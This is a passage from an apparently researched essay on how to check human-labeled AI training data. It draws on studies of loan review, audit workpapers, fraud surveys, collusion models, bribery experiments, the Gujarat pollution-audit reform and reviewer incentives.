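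This can save a bank money overall. The average application that needed approval was for about €139,000, and the bank expected to recover about 69% of such a loan after a default. The 30 avoided defaults would therefore have cost about €1.3 million. The 170 good loans would have earned about €470,000 over the same two years, at the margin of roughly 1% a year that Berg uses.

Reversing every label a reviewer rejects can make preference data much worse. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a strict reviewer rejects 30 of them along with 170 correct ones, reversing all 200 would leave 190 wrong. Discarding the 200 would leave only 20 wrong among the remaining 800, or 2.5%. A strict reviewer can therefore be useful for choosing which labels to drop or send to an adjudicator, even when letting that reviewer change them would be a mistake. But dropping labels may also remove examples the model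 needs, because the rejected items are probably harder than average.

Approving answers as safe enough to train on is more like lending, because accepting an unsafe one can do far more harm than rejecting a safe one.

### Six Swiss banks where review did less

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for small businesses. About 77% of the ratings needed approval from a second person, a credit officer. The incentives resembled those at the mortgage bank. Loan officers' pay depended directly or indirectly on how much they lent, while credit officers' pay did not.

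All six banks used the same rating tool. It first calculated a score from the business's accounts and repayment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions about the business, such as the quality of its management and the outlook for its industry, mostly by choosing below average, average or above average. The tool combined the score and the answers into a rating from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely). A loan officer who disagreed with the rating could override it, but had to file a report giving reasons. If the rating needed approval, a credit officer reviewed the entire file and could change the rating.

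Loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval, and in those cases they proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher on average, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch. The credit officers expected some of this and corrected ratings downwards, but reversed only about one in eight of the notches that loan officers had added. They mostly corrected overrides, reversing about one in six, and barely corrected generous answers to the seven questions.

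Experienced loan officers appear to have learned this. The table shows how much higher officers rated a business when the rating needed approval, comparing those who had completed more than the median of 22 ratings with those who had completed fewer.

| Source of the increase | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the seven questions | 0.05 notches | 0.13 notches |
| Overrides | 0.16 notches | 0.07 notches |
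| Total | 0.21 notches | 0.20 notches |

The total increase hardly differed between the two groups. With experience, loan officers shifted the increase from overrides, which credit officers often reversed, to the answers that credit officers rarely challenged. Having a rating corrected had no measurable effect on the next rating a loan officer proposed.

Review did not fully offset the inflation it had caused. For ratings that needed approval, loan officers' judgment raised the rating by an average of 0.28 notches, and credit officers then took off 0.12, leaving a net increase of 0.16. For ratings that nobody reviewed, loan officers' judgment added only 0.06. These simple averages don't adjust for differences between clients, but they suggest that reviewed ratings ended up slightly more generous.

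Most of these banks required approval for nearly all ratings or for almost none, so Brown and colleagues are largely comparing different banks, which weakens the comparison. Only one bank had many ratings that required approval and many that didn't. At that bank, the increase was 0.09 notches after allowing for the loan officers' experience, which is small enough to be due to chance.

They could check ratings against later defaults at only two of the banks, using 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults. Businesses that a loan officer had rated more highly than their accounts alone would justify were less likely to default, and this held about equally for reviewed and unreviewed ratings. The loan officers apparently knew something useful beyond the accounts, and gave many of their generous ratings to clients who deserved them. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to who defaulted.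 With so few defaults, the test could have missed a small benefit, but it provides no evidence that the corrections made the ratings more accurate.

### How both results can be true

The two kinds of reviewer had different information to check. A risk manager at the mortgage bank could compare a stated income with the documents and find rent that had been counted twice. Such facts are hard information, meaning that someone who has never met the client can verify them. A Swiss credit officer who doubted that a firm's managers were above average had little to compare that judgment with. The loan officer knew the client, so a credit officer who overruled the loan officer could easily replace a better judgment with a worse one. Brown and colleagues give a similar explanation for the difference, which is that small-business lending leaves loan officers more discretion.

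The studies also measured different outcomes. Berg counted defaults among the loans that the bank made, which a risk manager could reduce by rejecting applicants who would have defaulted. The Swiss study measured whether changes to a rating made it a better predictor of default. A reviewer might be good at rejecting bad loans but unable to tell whether a borrower should be rated 5 or 6.

Another possible reason is that the banks chose different cases for review. The mortgage bank sent its risk managers the riskier applications, about 11% of the total. The Swiss banks chose cases based on the size of their exposure to the client and the loan officer's rank. The businesses whose ratings needed approval had almost exactly the same average financial score as the rest, so the credit officers spent much of their time on ratings that were no more doubtful than usual.

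The mortgage result is most relevant to labels that the reviewer can check by looking something up, such as the year in the Berlin Wall item. When a label depends on taste or on how someone reads a policy, a project could still use a second person but should not assume that the reviewer's version is better.

The Swiss overrides came with written reasons, and they were the part of the rating that credit officers corrected. This suggests that asking for reasons can make some judgments easier to check. A labeling project could ask labelers to quote the sentence they based their choice on. It should then watch the fields that need no explanation, because the experienced loan officers moved their exaggeration to such fields.

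The incentives in lending are less similar to those in labeling. A loan officer wants the loan approved, so a reviewer knows that the file probably favors approval. A labeler paid by the item gains nothing from choosing one answer over another and mainly has a reason to work fast. If the project also pays reviewers by the item, they have the same reason to hurry. To copy the mortgage bank, a project would pay reviewers a fixed wage and hold them responsible for errors that a later audit finds. No one has shown that this pay arrangement alone would produce the mortgage bank's result, since the Swiss banks had opposing incentives too.

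### What reviewers find in audit files

Accounting firms have a more direct equivalent of label review. Auditors record their tests and conclusions in workpapers, which more senior colleagues check. Bamber and Ramsay write in *Workpaper Reviews* that audit managers spend more than half their time on these checks. Reviewers rarely find more than half of the errors that researchers plant in a set of workpapers.

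Reviewers of different rank find different errors. In a 1994 study, Ramsay found that audit managers were better at spotting conceptual errors, such as a conclusion that the evidence does not support, while seniors, the auditors ranked below them, were better at spotting mechanical errors, such as a wrong total. A later experiment found the same pattern between seniors and the junior staff who report to them. In that experiment, a senior paired with a junior caught more errors than two seniors or two juniors did.

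Bamber and Ramsay report that audits did not become more efficient when each rank of reviewer looked only for the errors it was good at finding, although the profession's guidance advised this. A labeling project might therefore do better to use reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a subject expert and an experienced labeler, and let each look for any kind of error.

A second person can improve judgments without being a superior. In an experiment published in 1985, Trotman and Yetton found that a manager's review made auditors' judgments more consistent, but that combining the judgments of two seniors, who rank below managers, did about as well. This result lends some support to blind second labels.

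Reviewers may also be better at checking a kind of work they have done themselves. *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality* compared junior auditors who had prepared basic audit tests before reviewing workpapers with others who only reviewed. The auditors who had prepared tests found more of the planted mechanical errors. A project could easily apply this by having new reviewers label items for a while and experienced ones label occasionally.

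Auditors' confidence in their reviews is a poor guide to how good the reviews are. In *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005) found that seniors and junior staff were equally overconfident in their judgments about both mechanical and conceptual errors. A reviewer's confidence that a batch of labels is clean therefore can't replace measuring what share of errors the reviewer catches.

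Reviewers' judgments also depend on whose work they are reviewing. *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence* (2015) found that experienced managers and partners judged work differently depending on how competent they thought the subordinate was. That is reasonable if the reputation is accurate, but a trusted labeler's mistakes could get less scrutiny. Hiding labelers' names from reviewers would prevent this, but it would also remove useful information about whose work needs the most checking.

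*A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors tailor their work to their reviewer's preferences, but reviewers were less aware that their own subordinates do the same. Labelers who learn that a reviewer likes short answers could start choosing them, and the reviewer would find less to correct even if the labels were getting worse.

### Weak controls and later fraud

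We can learn little about deliberate fraud from honest mistakes and lending decisions. The best evidence on fraud comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that led auditors to publish opinions on companies' internal controls. An auditor reports a "material weakness" if a company's controls are so poor that a serious misstatement in its accounts could get past them.

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested whether these reports were a warning sign of fraud by top managers. According to Naked Capitalism's *Sarbanes-Oxley Internal Controls Provisions Forecast Accounting Fraud* (2017), they examined about 14,000 opinions from 2004 to 2007, of which roughly 1,500 reported a material weakness. They then looked for frauds that came to light later, counting settled shareholder lawsuits and US government enforcement actions.

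The working-paper version, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), matches each company that had a material weakness with a similar company that had none. Fraud was later discovered at 2.49% of the companies with a weakness and 0.92% of those without, a ratio of 2.7. A second method, which statistically adjusts for differences between companies, gives a smaller gap of 1.24 percentage points, or 78% of the average rate.

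An auditor's report of material weakness is a real warning of fraud, but not a very specific one. According to a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017), 36 of 127 frauds followed such a report. Auditors had given no such warning in the other 72% of cases. If there were about 1,500 of these reports, around 98% were not followed by any known fraud.

Publishing a weakness might also lead people to discover fraud they would otherwise have missed. To test this, Donelson and colleagues excluded cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness and allowed for extra work by auditors the following year. The association remained. The companies with weaknesses also had more suspicious accounts by a separate measure, which suggests they really did commit more fraud.

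These results give only limited support to splitting duties. The association came entirely from weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as an ineffective internal audit department. Weaknesses in how a company handled a particular account or process did not predict fraud, and the fraud occurred in the same area as a specific weakness in only five cases. Requiring two people to handle one kind of transaction is usually a control on a particular process. It may still stop a clerk from stealing, but the study covered top managers, who can tell both people what to do.

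The manager who sets the deadline for a labeling project can usually also lower the required agreement rate or tell reviewers to approve everything that is left. Separating labelers from reviewers doesn't prevent this. Someone outside the project would have to audit the finished data and report to a person who doesn't depend on the deadline.

### What fraud investigators report

Surveys of known frauds cover theft by ordinary employees as well. The largest is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness that contributed to the fraud in 33% of cases, someone overriding existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%.

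The first and third figures suggest that many organizations had no effective check at all, and a second person might have helped some of them. The 19% shows that having a formal control is not enough. An owner of labeled data can at least record overrides by logging every time somebody skips a review or reopens a rejected batch.

The median fraud cost $84,000 and lasted 10 months where managers regularly reviewed accounts or transactions, compared with $186,000 and 18 months where they did not. The survey can't establish that management review caused the difference. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had investigated in a period of almost two years, and could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The cases are not a random sample of frauds, and they leave out frauds that nobody discovered and organizations where a control prevented fraud altogether.

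Organizations that have a given control also tend to differ in other ways from those that don't. Even employee support programs, which are not designed to detect fraud, are associated with a 36% lower median loss in the same survey. Some of that difference is probably because organizations with these programs are better run, and the figure for management review may be inflated for the same reason. Segregation of duties is not among the 18 controls that ACFE compares, so the survey provides no estimate of its effect.

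The survey is more informative about how frauds are discovered. Tips uncovered 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review, and more than half of the tips came from employees. People who work alongside a fraudster can notice things that never appear in the file a reviewer sees. In a labeling project, labelers might know that a colleague is pasting in answers from a chatbot, or that a team has agreed to pick the first answer whenever it is short of time. A confidential way to report this would cost much less than a second review of every item.

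ACFE also says that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip if their organization gave them fraud training. It bases this on the fact that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. However, 67% of the organizations trained their employees, so we would expect about 67% of whistleblowers to have been trained even if training had no effect. The 71% figure is evidence of a small difference at most.

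### When a second person costs more than the fraud

Jones (1996), in *Effect of separation of duties on firm costs and employee incentives*, modeled a company that divides a task between employees to reduce errors and theft. In the model, if the company has to hire extra people to do this, the separation will more likely than not cost more than it saves. Rearranging duties among existing staff is cheaper, as a labeling project does when labelers review one another's items.

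The model also suggests that separating duties may increase the amount stolen. Someone who needs an accomplice has to go to the trouble of recruiting one, so a small theft may no longer be worthwhile while a larger one still is. Jones did not test this possibility on real companies, but if it does happen, an owner who sees fewer small frauds after splitting a task can't assume that the total loss has fallen.

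## What happens when the worker and the checker cooperate?

A checker protects the owner of the data only if the checker gains more by reporting bad work than by keeping quiet. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a new way of choosing, paying and checking the auditors cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

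### What silence is worth

The standard model of collusion comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), in which an owner hires a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the owner does not. A worker with an easy job can therefore pretend it is hard, do less and collect the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can hide this proof but not forge it. The worker will pay the supervisor to hide it, so to get an honest report, the owner must offer the supervisor more for the proof than the worker would offer to hide it.

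Suppose a labeler has been choosing answers without reading them. If the reviewer reports this, the labeler will lose the job and $200 of future income. The labeler would pay up to $200 for the reviewer's silence, so preventing a bribe requires that the reviewer gain more than $200 by reporting. Labelers can also trade favors. If two of them review each other's work, each can pass the other's mistakes and expect the same in return, so a project that uses labelers as reviewers should avoid pairing them this way.

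The assumption that supervisors can't forge proof is less realistic in labeling, because a reviewer can easily reject a correct label. An owner who paid reviewers for every rejection would get more false corrections. Paying only for rejections that an adjudicator upholds would be safer.

A harsher penalty for the labeler may not help either. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, point out that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer an auditor. If the labeler stood to lose $400, the reviewer would have to gain more than $400 by reporting to be sure of refusing a bribe. In their model, the owner can use internal auditors, who are free but may collude, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The owner's best plan may be to rely on internal auditors and send in an external one at random.

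A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Let *L* be what the labeler loses if the bad work comes to light, and *R* the reviewer's reward for reporting it. If the reviewer keeps quiet, an outside auditor will discover the bad work with probability *q*, and the reviewer will then lose *F*. Silence is now worth only (1 − *q*)*L* to the labeler, because the auditor may expose the work anyway. The reviewer does better by reporting if:

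*R* + *qF* > (1 − *q*)*L*

With *L* = $200, *F* = $1,000 and *q* = 10%, the labeler would offer up to $180 and the reviewer would face an expected loss of $100, so any reward above $80 is enough. Without outside audits, the reward would have to exceed $200. If the auditor's chance of discovering the bad work is above one in six, the owner doesn't need to offer a reward.

### How many audits would deter a pair?

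A labeler and a reviewer can often collude without a bribe, because both gain from the same shortcut. Suppose they agree to rush, and together gain $4 for each bad item they pass. An outside audit catches each bad item with probability *q*, and they lose $200 of future income if caught. Their expected loss on each bad item is $200 × *q*, which is more than $4 if *q* is above 2%. Audits that catch slightly more than 2% of bad items would therefore deter them, and would cost far less than a second reviewer for every item.

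This assumes the auditor recognizes every bad item. An auditor who recognizes only 60% of them would have to check about 3.3% of items to produce the same risk.

The audits also have to happen quickly. If the results arrive only when the project ends, a pair who pass 60 bad items will have gained $240, which is more than they can lose even if the auditor checks everything. An owner could prevent this by auditing every few days or by holding back part of the pay until the audit is complete. A pair who are about to leave also have less to lose. If they expect to earn only another $20, the chance of discovery has to be above 20% to deter them.

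*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between agreeing to misreport the result of a check and paying the supervisor not to check. In the model, the owner can ignore the second kind if checking is cheap and likely to reveal something. A reviewer who never opens the items may be detectable because they approve them impossibly fast, while one who reads the items and then lies takes a normal amount of time. Planted errors could expose both kinds of reviewer if the errors appear under the name of the labeler the reviewer is protecting.

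It may not be worth trying to stop all collusion. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a case where some auditors are honest but the owner can't tell which, so rewards for refusing bribes also go to auditors who would have refused anyway. But tolerating dishonest auditors weakens the deterrent for everyone they check. A project with mostly honest reviewers might do better to spend its money on random audits than on large rewards for all of them.

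### Collusion among known frauds

Collusion is common in the frauds that investigators report. Of the cases in ACFE's 2026 survey, 49% had two or more perpetrators.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Part of the increase reflects the number of people involved. Split between two people, $125,000 is $62,500 each, not much more than the median for someone acting alone. With three or more people, the median is at most $108,000 each, which is a larger difference. ACFE suggests that groups can bypass controls more easily. It is also possible that people recruit accomplices only for thefts big enough to share, as Jones's model of separated duties implies.

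The 49% does not mean that segregation of duties fails half the time, because the survey doesn't establish whether the people who colluded were supposed to be checking each other. For example, two clerks with the same job could steal together in a company that has never separated any duties. The survey also doesn't count the people who gave up on a fraud because they would have needed an accomplice.

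The survey's focus on each investigator's largest case probably inflates the figure too, because frauds by groups tend to be larger. As an extreme example, suppose every investigator had handled five cases and every fraud by a group was larger than every fraud by one person. Each investigator would then describe a group fraud if they had handled at least one. Group frauds would make up 49% of the survey if they were only 13% of all cases, since 1 − 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. The real distortion is probably smaller, because many frauds by one person are large, but the survey doesn't show how much smaller.

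Losses were larger when the partners came from outside the organization. The median loss was $372,000 when customers took part, $240,000 when vendors did, and $200,000 when other employees did. An organization that owns labeled data and watches only for collusion among its own staff could therefore miss the more expensive collusion with outsiders.

### Two officials, one bribe

The four-eyes principle is often recommended for preventing corruption, but laboratory tests have had mixed results. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a bribery game for real money. Replacing one official with two made corrupt deals more common.

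In each round, the briber and the official started with 12 units of money. The briber could send some to the official, and the experimenter tripled it. The official could reject the money, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and grant the briber a favor. The favor cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16, and cost the public 24. The "public" was other participants in some sessions and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in others. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention corruption.

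If the briber sent 5 units and the official granted the favor, both ended the round with 23. If the official kept the money and did nothing, the official ended with 27 and the briber with 7. Bribery was therefore risky for the briber, and the official's temptation to cheat the briber protected the public. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who granted the favor could hope for more bribes later.

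In the version with two officials, each first voted without knowing the other's choice. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. The honest choice won if they never agreed, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a successful bribe. With two, the figure was 47% when each received the full tripled bribe and 42% when they split it. The first votes alone would not have produced this increase, because both officials initially wanted to grant the favor in only 24% of deals in one version and 22% in the other, about the same as for a single official. When they disagreed at first, the honest official could veto the deal, but it still went through 73% of the time if each got the full bribe and 53% if they split it.

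The chat messages may explain this, since only about 12% of the 132 statements mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for a strategy that would earn more. Pairs of officials also used bribes more shrewdly than individuals did, usually refusing favors for small bribes and granting them for large ones.

The main lesson for labeling is to collect and save reviewers' independent judgments before they talk to each other. If one of two reviewers rejects an item, an adjudicator should see that rejection even if the reviewers later agree to approve. The experiment is less informative about reviewers whose incentives differ from the labeler's. Schikora's two officials had the same job and the same reason to accept, and no auditor was looking for corrupt deals. The loan officers and risk managers in Berg's mortgage bank had different jobs and incentives.

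Other experiments had different results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) used two bribers instead of two officials. This had no effect when people played only once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The closest equivalent in labeling would be requiring two labelers to agree before either can win a favor from a reviewer, which is less common than adding a second reviewer.

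In *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found that the four-eyes principle significantly reduced corruption by making deals more uncertain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. A team leader who knows which reviewers will pass anything could play the same role in a labeling project.

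These results may differ because a second person makes a corrupt deal harder only when the people involved can't easily find out what the others will do. In Schikora's experiment, officials could chat and vote again, and in Fan's, go-betweens supplied this information. No single experiment tested this explanation against the alternatives, and the games also differed in other ways.

### The auditors of Gujarat

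The Gujarat study tested a checking system in real workplaces. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

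A plant could look for an auditor who would give it a good report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. An auditor known for leniency could expect more business, so no plant had to ask for a false report or offer a separate bribe.

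The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant. It was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
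- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

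Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise backchecks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems directly. The table shows readings of airborne particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter.

| Particle readings | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system: just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
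| New system: just within it | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just within the limit. With such a reading, a plant avoids a penalty without looking suspiciously clean, and the auditor can write it down without measuring anything. The backchecks showed no cluster of readings just within the limit, which is strong evidence that auditors were inventing theirs.

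Across all pollutants, the backchecks found 56% of readings within the limit at plants under the old system, while the auditors reported nearly 85%. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points. The remaining cluster of particle readings shows that some false reporting continued.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system. A labeling project that replaces its reviewers because their work is poor may find that the new ones soon behave the same way.

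The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Nobody can tell which of the four changes caused the improvement, because each plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop an auditor from also taking money from the plant, and backchecks alone would leave auditors wanting to please the plants that hired them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

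The evidence on individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise backcheck.

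### Rotation and the fear of a successor

Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not keep auditors honest, but a similar rule at a multinational bank in Argentina improved reports, though only part of the time. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied loan officers who managed the bank's relationships with smaller businesses and also rated how likely each business was to repay. Bad news about a client could reflect badly on the officer managing that client. The bank recommended moving each client to a new officer after three years.

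The working-paper version, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), reports that during the first two years of a relationship, officers' ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks and less useful for predicting default. The optimism disappeared in the third year, as the handover approached. At the end of the second year, businesses rated 2 on the bank's five-point scale were no more likely to default than those rated 1, the safest grade, but by the end of the third year they were 28 percentage points more likely to. Both comparisons control for other banks' ratings of the same businesses.

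Expecting a handover seems to have been enough to produce the pattern, because it also appeared among clients who ended up staying with their officer. Ratings that a computer calculated from financial data did not show it, so the businesses themselves probably had not changed.

Officers had good reason to report problems before a successor did. An officer who downgraded a client in the third year later managed about 15% fewer businesses. If a successor revealed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as great. The successor suffered no such damage from reporting it early in the new relationship.

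Rotation can also make people less careful. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that rotation works best with hard information. Without such information, management can't tell whether the old officer or the new one caused a problem, so both have less reason to work hard. They found that rotation can hurt performance, using bank loan data.

Rotation put pressure on loan officers because the new officer took over the same businesses and could discover what the old one had hidden. In a labeling project, a new reviewer normally receives new items and never sees what the previous reviewer approved. To create the same pressure, the project owner would have to rotate reviewers, record who made each decision, and give each new reviewer a sample of the old approvals. The sample should come at unpredictable times, because the loan officers' ratings were least informative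 when a handover was still far off.

Like the mortgage bank's reviews, this would probably work better for factual errors than for preferences, because a new reviewer's preference for the other answer doesn't show that anyone was careless.

### Where collusion could enter a labeling project

An outside vendor may employ both the labelers and the reviewers, and then report its own error rate to the AI developer that pays it. The vendor is then in much the same position as a plant in Gujarat, because it chooses and pays the people who check its work. Separating the two roles within the vendor doesn't solve this problem. Even without bribes, reviewers may go easy on the vendor if they understand that it could lose its contract, and they could lose their jobs, over a high reported error rate.

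Paying reviewers for each item they finish can accidentally create a similar incentive. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 per item and takes two minutes to approve a label, but six to correct one and explain why. The reviewer would earn $30 an hour by approving everything and $10 by correcting everything. In the extra four minutes each correction takes, the reviewer could earn $2 by approving two more items, so there is a reason to approve bad labels even if the labeler offers nothing. A fixed wage, like the one Berg's risk managers received, would remove this incentive.

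Private chat groups are a particular threat to blind second labels. Labelers who share their answers will agree on everything, so their mistakes will never reach the adjudicator. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, two independent labelers and an adjudicator left 1.9% of labels wrong. If the second labeler copied the first, all 10% would remain wrong, and the agreement rate would be 100%. A group can also share the answers to planted items, which lets careless labelers pass the test.

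Labelers may prevent many mistakes by discussing an unclear guideline, so not all conversation between them is harmful. An owner could offer an official place for such questions and keep live items out of it. Anyone who still shares answers to live items in private is then clearly breaking a rule.

A simpler way to defeat separation is for one person to control both a labeler's account and a reviewer's account, so that the records show two people. The owner can look for accounts that use the same device or payment details, but a match is not proof, because relatives or colleagues may share a computer.

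Random assignment makes all of these arrangements harder to exploit. If a project has 50 reviewers and a labeler has one accomplice among them, the accomplice will receive only 2% of that labeler's items. If 20 of the reviewers belong to the same private group as the labeler, the group will receive 40%. Requiring two randomly chosen reviewers to approve each item would reduce the share reviewed only by group members to about 16%. None of this works if reviewers can choose items from a list or skip them until a friend's work appears.

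### Telling collusion from spam

Labelers can do much of their cheating alone, by pasting or fabricating feedback, so the more than 350 removals in the preference project described earlier are not evidence of collusion. Identical text from two labelers is more suspicious, but they may have used the same chatbot.

To show collusion, an owner needs evidence of coordination, and messages or payments would be the clearest. A reviewer who is unusually lenient with one labeler is a weaker sign, but an owner can look for it in the project's records. Suppose a reviewer normally passes 40% of wrong labels, and an outside audit finds that this reviewer checked 30 wrong labels from one labeler. At the normal rate, the reviewer would pass about 12 of them, and passing 27 by chance would be almost impossible.

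Passing 16 would be much weaker evidence, because a reviewer with no favorites would pass at least that many about 10% of the time. A project with 40 labelers and 10 reviewers has 400 possible pairs, so about 40 of them could look this suspicious by chance.

Even a very unusual pair may be innocent. For example, the same trainer may have taught both of them to misread the guidelines in the same way. To check, an owner could give some of the labeler's items to a reviewer who had similar training but no contact with the labeler. If that reviewer passes the same errors, a shared misunderstanding is more likely than a deal.

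None of the studies above measures how often labelers and reviewers collude. The bank and pollution results show that checkers respond to incentives, but those checkers dealt repeatedly with the same clients and had more money at stake. A labeler who never learns who reviews an item has little chance to collude with the reviewer. The stakes could be much higher if an outsider wanted to corrupt safety labels.

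### Copying the Gujarat reforms

An AI developer could copy the Gujarat system by hiring reviewers separately from the vendor that supplies the labels. It would assign items to reviewers at random and pay them a fee that covers the time a careful check takes. A third group would then recheck 20% of the reviewed items, which adds 2,000 judgments for every 10,000 items. Reviewers could earn a bonus based on the rechecks, as in Gujarat, where the most accurate half of auditors earned about 17% more than the average fee.

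The bonus would be the hardest part to transfer. Auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so an auditor could usually earn the bonus by measuring properly. With preference labels, the bonus would reward reviewers for guessing what the backchecker likes. The developer could limit the bonus to factual items and clear breaches of the guidelines, and pay a flat fee for everything else.

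## Do people work less carefully when someone else will check?

A second check can fail without collusion, because each person may leave mistakes for the other to catch. In laboratory experiments where one person works after another, those who go first, as labelers do, have mostly kept up their effort. Those who go second, as reviewers do, sometimes check less if they can see that the first person's work is good. When two people do the same check side by side and nobody looks at their individual results, both may put in less effort.

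### Three reasons to slacken

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on emergencies. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear too. In a labeling project, diffusion of responsibility can affect both labelers and reviewers when a job is nobody's in particular. If ten people notice that two guidelines contradict each other, each may assume that someone else has reported it.

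Social loafing is a drop in effort on shared work. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others are doing it with them. Karau and Williams's 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies found a moderate average loss of effort, about 0.44 standard deviations. A larger meta-analysis by Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, covered 622 comparisons and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. It deliberately included research on people who work harder in teams, so the average matters less than the conditions that changed effort: whether the team needed people's contributions, whether they could compare themselves with others, and whether anyone could evaluate their work.

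Loafing is therefore a bigger danger for reviewers than for labelers. A reviewer who follows an excellent labeler finds few errors and may feel unnecessary, whereas the labeler still has to produce a label that the reviewer will see. Two blind labelers are also at risk, because each duplicates the other's work.

Rational slackening is taking less care because a later check will probably repair a mistake, so the mistake does less harm. It doesn't depend on group psychology. It mainly concerns the labeler, although a reviewer can reason the same way if an adjudicator or auditor comes next. Sah and Stiglitz's screeners, who set looser standards when someone else would check, were slackening in this sense.

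### When review hides the labeler's effort

Whether it is rational for a labeler to work less carefully depends on how the owner rewards them. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, models an analyst whose report passes through a chain of reviewers before anyone decides what to pay. The reviewers can't see how hard the analyst worked. Effort makes the first report more likely to be right, but a good reviewer will often fix a wrong one, so the final result reveals little about the analyst.

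The size of this effect depends on the detection rate *d* and the false-correction rate *f*. A correct label has a 1 − *f* chance of staying correct, and a wrong one has a *d* chance of being corrected. With *d* = 60% and *f* = 2%, those chances are 98% and 60%, a difference of 38 percentage points. So if a labeler's accuracy rises by 10 points, the accuracy of the final data rises by only 3.8 points.

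Suppose careful reading takes an extra 5 cents' worth of the labeler's time per item and raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. For labels with two options, the table shows how large a bonus would make the extra time worthwhile.

| The labeler earns the bonus if | Gain in the chance of a bonus from careful work | Smallest bonus that pays |
|---|---|---|
| An audit finds the first label right | 10 points | $0.50 |
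| The reviewer leaves the label unchanged | 5.8 points | $0.86 |
| The final label is right | 3.8 points | $1.32 |

Ye proves that rewarding labelers for labels that reviewers leave unchanged works better than rewarding them for correct final labels if reviewers repair at least half of the mistakes. If reviewers approve everything, a bonus for unchanged labels rewards careless work as much as careful work. Auditing the first label motivates the labeler best, but requires the owner to keep that label instead of overwriting it.

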